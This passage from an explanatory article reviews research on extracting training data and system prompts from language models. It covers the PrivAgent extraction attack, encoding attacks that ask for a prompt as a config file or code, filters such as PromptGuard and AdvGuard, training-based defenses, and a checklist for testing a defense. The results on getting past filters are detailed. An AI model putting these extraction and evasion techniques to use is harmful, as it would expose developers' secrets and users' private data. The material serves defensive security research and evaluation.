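This is much stronger evidence than the OLMo result. Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, and counted each part of the book once. They also tried a novel published after the four models were trained, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

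The table can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and each row shows a single run. *Harry Potter* isn't typical either. The researchers mostly chose books that an open Llama model was known to have memorized, and even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. A private document that appeared once in the training data would probably be much harder to extract. The experiments date from August and September 2025, and the companies have since released newer models, which may have the same problem but weren't tested.

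A high percentage can also come from a loose measure. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper on books, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 answers for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which could reveal the wording, and there was no control with unseen books. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. Cooper also co-wrote the Nasr and Ahmed papers, so the stricter standard comes largely from an overlapping group of researchers. The objections hold regardless of who makes them, and they mostly apply to PrivAgent's 5.9% too.

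### Leakage can rise after harmless training

A model that passes a test may fail it after further training, even if the new data contains nothing private. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used reinforcement learning to train three open models to answer factual questions. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the failed energy company's emails. PrivAgent uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker instead of the target model.

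DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 31 of the 200 addresses before the training and 74 after. Qwen3.5-397B went from 10 to 27, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 1 to 10. Refusal rates fell by about five percentage points for the two Qwen models and didn't change for DeepSeek, so a developer who checked only refusals could easily have missed the increase.

Zhang and Mireshghallah removed addresses that followed the most obvious patterns, such as first name and last name. They also asked for 100 invented addresses, and the model produced none of them in the run they plot. This control is weaker than it looks because the invented addresses contained arbitrary numbers, while a model might still guess a real address based on a nickname. The reported figures also come from the checkpoint with the highest recall, which makes the effect look larger. Still, the rise appeared in all three models, which is a good reason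 to repeat a leak test after every round of training.

### What a sound test should report

The number of queries matters most when a test finds nothing. If a prompt produces a given passage with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 20,000 tries, this chance reaches 95% only if *p* is at least 0.00015. A model can memorize much text whose *p* is below such a limit. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries.

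A report on training data extraction should therefore give:

- the number of distinct passages extracted, with near-duplicates merged, alongside the share of queries that succeeded;
- the minimum length of a match and whether it had to be exact. Fifty tokens is a sensible default for prose, but it would miss a phone number or an email address, which need exact matching and a check for lucky guesses;
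- the result of the same attack on similar text that the model never saw;
- how much of the target text, or of its content, the prompts already contained;
- the total number of queries and their cost, including those used to train the attacker, and the number of training runs that failed;
- the exact version of the model and the date of the test;
- what kind of text came out, with examples from every stage of the attack. A public product description and a private address can both count as one success, but they do very different harm.

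## Defending a model and checking that the defense holds

Researchers have tried most of the defenses below only against system prompt extraction. The first step in protecting training data is to remove sensitive text before training, and Nie and colleagues note that model developers increasingly do this. Similarly, the first step in protecting a system prompt is to leave out anything that would do serious harm if it leaked.

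### Keeping secrets out of the system prompt

In the survey by Yang and colleagues, some leaked prompts contained credentials, and 2.9% contained developers' personal details, such as home addresses. Developers can remove all of this with little effort. The key to a paid service can stay on the application's server, where ordinary code adds it to each request and the model never sees it.

Access rules should also be enforced in code. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) point out that if the model decides whether a disclosure is allowed, an attacker can influence that decision through the same conversation. Their system, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and uses checks outside the model's conversation on every attempt to write or share them. Against one attack on AI assistants that hold personal data, it cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%.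 With FlowSeal, the assistants scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best rival defense. Shim and colleagues did not test system prompts, but the principle applies to them too, because code can enforce a rule even when the attacker has read it.

People disagree about whether the rest of the system prompt should count as a secret. Yang and colleagues compare it to the core logic of a program and treat it as intellectual property. They also note that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. In one of their examples, attackers could use leaked instructions from the coding agent Windsurf to abuse a tool and steal configuration files. But the tool was already poorly protected, and hiding the instructions would only have made the weakness harder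 to find.

Of the six platforms in the survey, Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four acknowledged the reports without rating them, and OpenAI's policy is that model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program.

A developer can try to keep a prompt private for commercial reasons while still assuming that a determined attacker will read it. If the worst result of a competitor publishing the prompt would be lost sales, the defenses below may be worth adding. If publication would let strangers spend the developer's money or see customers' data, the application itself needs fixing first.

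### Input filters

A guardrail is a separate filter that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Nie and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for attempts to override instructions or break safety rules. They placed it in front of the target and sent the adversarial prompts each method had already found.

| Attack | GPT-4o, no filter (WES) | GPT-4o with PromptGuard (WES) | GPT Store applications extracted with PromptGuard |
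|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 0.471 | – | 0 of 12 |
| PromptFuzz | 0.655 | 0.408 | 0 of 12 |
| ReAct-Leak | 0.599 | 0.000 | 0 of 12 |
| PLeak | n/a | n/a | 2 of 12 |
| PrivAgent | 0.745 | 0.745 | 12 of 12 |

The GPT Store column uses the same loose standard as the unfiltered test, but the contrast is still large. Nie and colleagues suspect that PromptGuard was trained on prompts like the handcrafted ones but not on any like PrivAgent's. PLeak's result fits this explanation because its prompts also got past PromptGuard, although they extracted very little.

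PrivAgent's score did fall on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.718 to 0.589. Each score averages five prompts, so the drop is roughly what one would expect if PromptGuard blocked one of them. By the same reasoning, about three of PromptFuzz's five prompts got past the filter on GPT-4o. PromptFuzz's zero in the GPT Store is therefore puzzling, because the prompts used there also came from training on GPT-4o. Perhaps Nie and colleagues sent only one prompt per application.

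PrivAgent trained without the filter and still mostly got past it. An adaptive attack, which the attacker optimizes again with the defense in place, could probably do better by giving blocked prompts a reward of zero.

Newer filters still miss many of PrivAgent's queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested PromptGuard 2, Meta's successor to PromptGuard, and LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit. PromptGuard 2 caught 94% to 97% of the queries from an older attack based on paraphrased requests, but only about 35% of PrivAgent's. LLM Guard caught about 71% of PrivAgent's. A filter's advertised detection rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks its makers tested it against.

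### Linking queries within a session

The same researchers built AdvGuard, which examines how a user's queries relate to each other as well as what each one contains. It works in three stages:

1. A classifier gives each query a risk score from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks those above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are close enough in meaning. Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large cluster, and a statistical test picks out clusters with unusually strong links.
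3. A small neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether the cluster looks like an attack or like ordinary work, such as repeated edits to a document. If it looks like an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

AdvGuard caught 94% to 99.5% of PrivAgent's queries. It also did well when its training data included none of PrivAgent's queries, which suggests that it had learned more than the wording of one attack.

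The researchers then put AdvGuard inside the attack loop, so PrivAgent had to train against it. The share of system prompts that PrivAgent extracted exactly fell from 0.84–0.95 to at most 0.01. On Qwen 2.5, though, ROUGE was still 0.52, so the outputs shared many words and phrases with the system prompts. PromptKeeper, which checks the model's answers, prevented exact leaks about as well but needs access to the system prompt and the model's output probabilities.

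These results come from small open models, including GPT-2 from 2019. The training loop may also have made the attack unusually hard. Training takes thousands of queries, and if they all count as one session, AdvGuard will soon refuse everything, leaving PrivAgent with nothing to learn from. A real attacker could avoid this by opening new accounts, which the researchers exclude from their threat model, or by training on another model and sending only the finished prompt.

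In that last case, only the first stage would protect the application, because the second and third stages need a cluster of at least 30 related queries to start. On its own, the first stage caught at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests and 69% in another. Those figures are more relevant than the headline result for developers worried about a single well-prepared query.

AdvGuard also wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.4% of harmless queries in the main tests, where one query in ten was an attack. Attacks on a real service are usually much rarer. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries will flag about ten harmless queries for every attack it catches. AdvGuard's delay of about 33 milliseconds per query is less of a problem than its false alarms.

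### Training the model to refuse

Developers who control a model's weights can train it to resist attacks. Nie and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B retrained with two existing defenses against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ trains the model on examples of correct behavior. SecAlign uses preference learning, which trains the model to favor better answers over worse ones.

StruQ barely helped. Handcrafted prompts scored 0.569 without it and 0.501 with it, so Nie and colleagues did not test it further. The 0.569 is identical to the handcrafted prompts' score on Llama-3.1-8B, which is not the model StruQ retrains, so the two scores may not compare the same model with and without the defense. Still, 0.501 is clearly too high for a working defense.

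When every attack was rerun against the model retrained with SecAlign, PrivAgent scored 0.085 and the other automated attacks scored between 0.079 and 0.092. On the fractional reading of WES, an attack that fails completely scores about 0.05, so almost nothing leaked.

The defense lowered the model's accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive or negative from 0.855 to 0.543, where guessing would give about 0.5. In one printed example, the model restated its instructions to an ordinary user instead of following them. A developer could hardly deploy this model, however well it resists attacks.

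Nie and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on PrivAgent's own adversarial prompts, each paired with a refusal. The diversity bonus helps here by varying the attacks that the model learns to refuse. They then retrained the attacks against the fine-tuned model. PrivAgent and PromptFuzz each scored 0.063, PLeak scored 0.127, and ReAct-Leak scored 0.155. The model's accuracy on film reviews stayed at 0.905, but its score on a question-answering test fell from 0.513 to 0.459, a relative loss of about 10%.

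This looks like a much better bargain than SecAlign, but three things make it hard to judge:

- The two versions of the paper disagree about the training set. The 2024 version includes handcrafted prompts as well as PrivAgent's, and the COLM version mentions only PrivAgent's. PromptFuzz starts from existing prompts, so its low score is weaker evidence of general resistance if the model had already trained on prompts like them.
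- Because PrivAgent's training sometimes fails, the score of 0.063 may partly reflect an attack agent that never learned to attack this model.
- Nie and colleagues did not test whether the model refuses harmless requests. The training set they describe pairs adversarial prompts with refusals and has no harmless examples to balance them. A model could learn from it to refuse anyone who asks for a summary of the conversation, and none of their usefulness tests would detect this.

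A model that refuses one kind of request may also still comply with another. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts and kept the 46 that all seven of their target models protected against direct requests. They then asked for the same text in another format, such as a configuration file or a code. More than 70% of attempts using structured formats succeeded, as judged by another model that counted partial and paraphrased leaks as successes. Adding one word to a request could change the result considerably. The targets included GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer new.

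Sahu and colleagues also found a defense that needs no retraining. They had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt once, and small changes in wording and structure significantly reduced the number of successful attacks.

### Protection against usefulness

Yang and colleagues compared seven defenses on LeakBench, a test set with 50 system prompts, 200 adversarial queries for each target model and about 5,000 harmless queries. A language model scored leakage and answer quality from 1 to 10. The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B for these defenses and for AREA, which Yang and colleagues developed.

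| Defense | How it works | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | changes the system prompt's text | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Repeated Prefix | changes the system prompt's text | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| Fake Prompt | changes the system prompt's text | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| Only Local Lookup | changes the system prompt's text | 7.09 | 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | checks answers for leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 |
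| PromptObfuscation | replaces the text with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | replaces the text with learned numbers | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | adds learned numbers to the text | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Changing the prompt's text takes little effort and keeps the application useful, but it doesn't stop modern attacks. PromptObfuscation and SysVec stop nearly all leakage by replacing the readable prompt with numbers trained to produce the same behavior on a sample of queries. Rules that the sample doesn't cover can get lost, which probably explains the lower quality.

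PromptKeeper's poor result conflicts with its near-perfect one in the AdvGuard tests, but both may be right because the attacks, models and scoring all differed. PromptKeeper also did much better on the other two LeakBench models, with leakage scores of about 2.5, although answer quality was low there too. Developers can't assume that a published result will hold for their own application.

AREA came from an attempt to explain why models ignore instructions to keep the system prompt private. As a model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that earlier token influences the next one. Yang and colleagues found that in successful attacks the model gave less attention to the protective instruction and more to the attacker's query, starting with the first token of the answer. Attention grows exponentially with a token's raw score,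 so small differences in score can matter. A score two points higher gives a token about 7.4 times the weight. The pattern is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that lost attention causes the leak.

AREA keeps the original system prompt, adds a protective instruction with a fixed refusal sentence, and then inserts a short block of trainable numbers, *s*. Training chooses *s* to minimize

$$\lambda_t L_t + \lambda_b L_b + \lambda_u L_u$$

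The first term, *L<sub>t</sub>*, falls as the model attends more to the protective instruction than to the user's query. *L<sub>b</sub>* falls as the model becomes more likely to answer attacks with the refusal sentence, and *L<sub>u</sub>* rises if the model's answers to harmless queries differ from those it would give without the defense. The λ values set the balance between the three goals.

Training takes about 9 minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 30 to 39 minutes for the two methods that replace the text. Developers have to repeat it whenever the prompt changes. It also requires the model's weights, so a developer who rents a commercial model cannot use AREA unless the provider offers it.

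LeakBench does not include PrivAgent, but two of Yang and colleagues' adaptive attacks resemble it. In the first, the attacker optimized queries on known system prompts and then tried them on unseen ones, as an outsider using PrivAgent would. AREA kept leakage well below the undefended level. In the second, the attacker chose the best queries by comparing the answers with the real secret, much as PrivAgent's reward does when developers test their own application. After 90 rounds, the answers' similarity in meaning to the secret had risen to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases. That is close to the 0.68 that a protective instruction alone scored on Llama-3.1-8B in the ordinary test. Giving less weight to usefulness restored some of the protection. AREA offers the best balance between protection and usefulness in this comparison, but a persistent attacker with good feedback can still increase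 leakage over time.

### Training against an attacker at scale

OpenAI has applied the idea behind Nie and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on a much larger scale, using attacks from its attacker, GPT-Red, to train its production models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red learns through self-play, training against defending models that are also learning, so both sides improve. It also reads the target's answers and revises its approach.

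GPT-Red, which targets prompt injection, found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained against GPT-Red, failed one-sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier on the company's hardest direct injection benchmark. These results don't show how well a model protects its system prompt.

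About 3.8% of stronger injections still succeeded. If each attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100. Training against a strong attacker can greatly reduce the failure rate, but an application still needs to limit repeated attempts and remain safe when one succeeds.

### Checking a defense

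A developer can check a defense as follows:

1. Before adding it, measure how much each attack extracts and how well the application does its normal work.
2. Attack again with the defense in place. For a filter, this means training the attacker against the filtered application, since old prompts show only whether the filter stops old prompts. Let the attacker start new sessions, as a real one could.
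3. If the attacker finds nothing, rule out a failed training run by attacking an undefended copy of the application.
4. Use kinds of attack that the defense did not train on. Holding back a few prompts of a familiar kind is not enough. Requests to change the format and attacks spread over several messages are good candidates.
5. Repeat the application's normal tasks and compare the results with those from step 1. General benchmarks can miss the loss of a rule that matters only to this application.
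6. Count refusals of harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as asking what the assistant can do or asking it to reformat the user's own document. If the application refuses none of 300 representative requests, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.
7. Run the whole check again after any change to the model, the system prompt or the filter.
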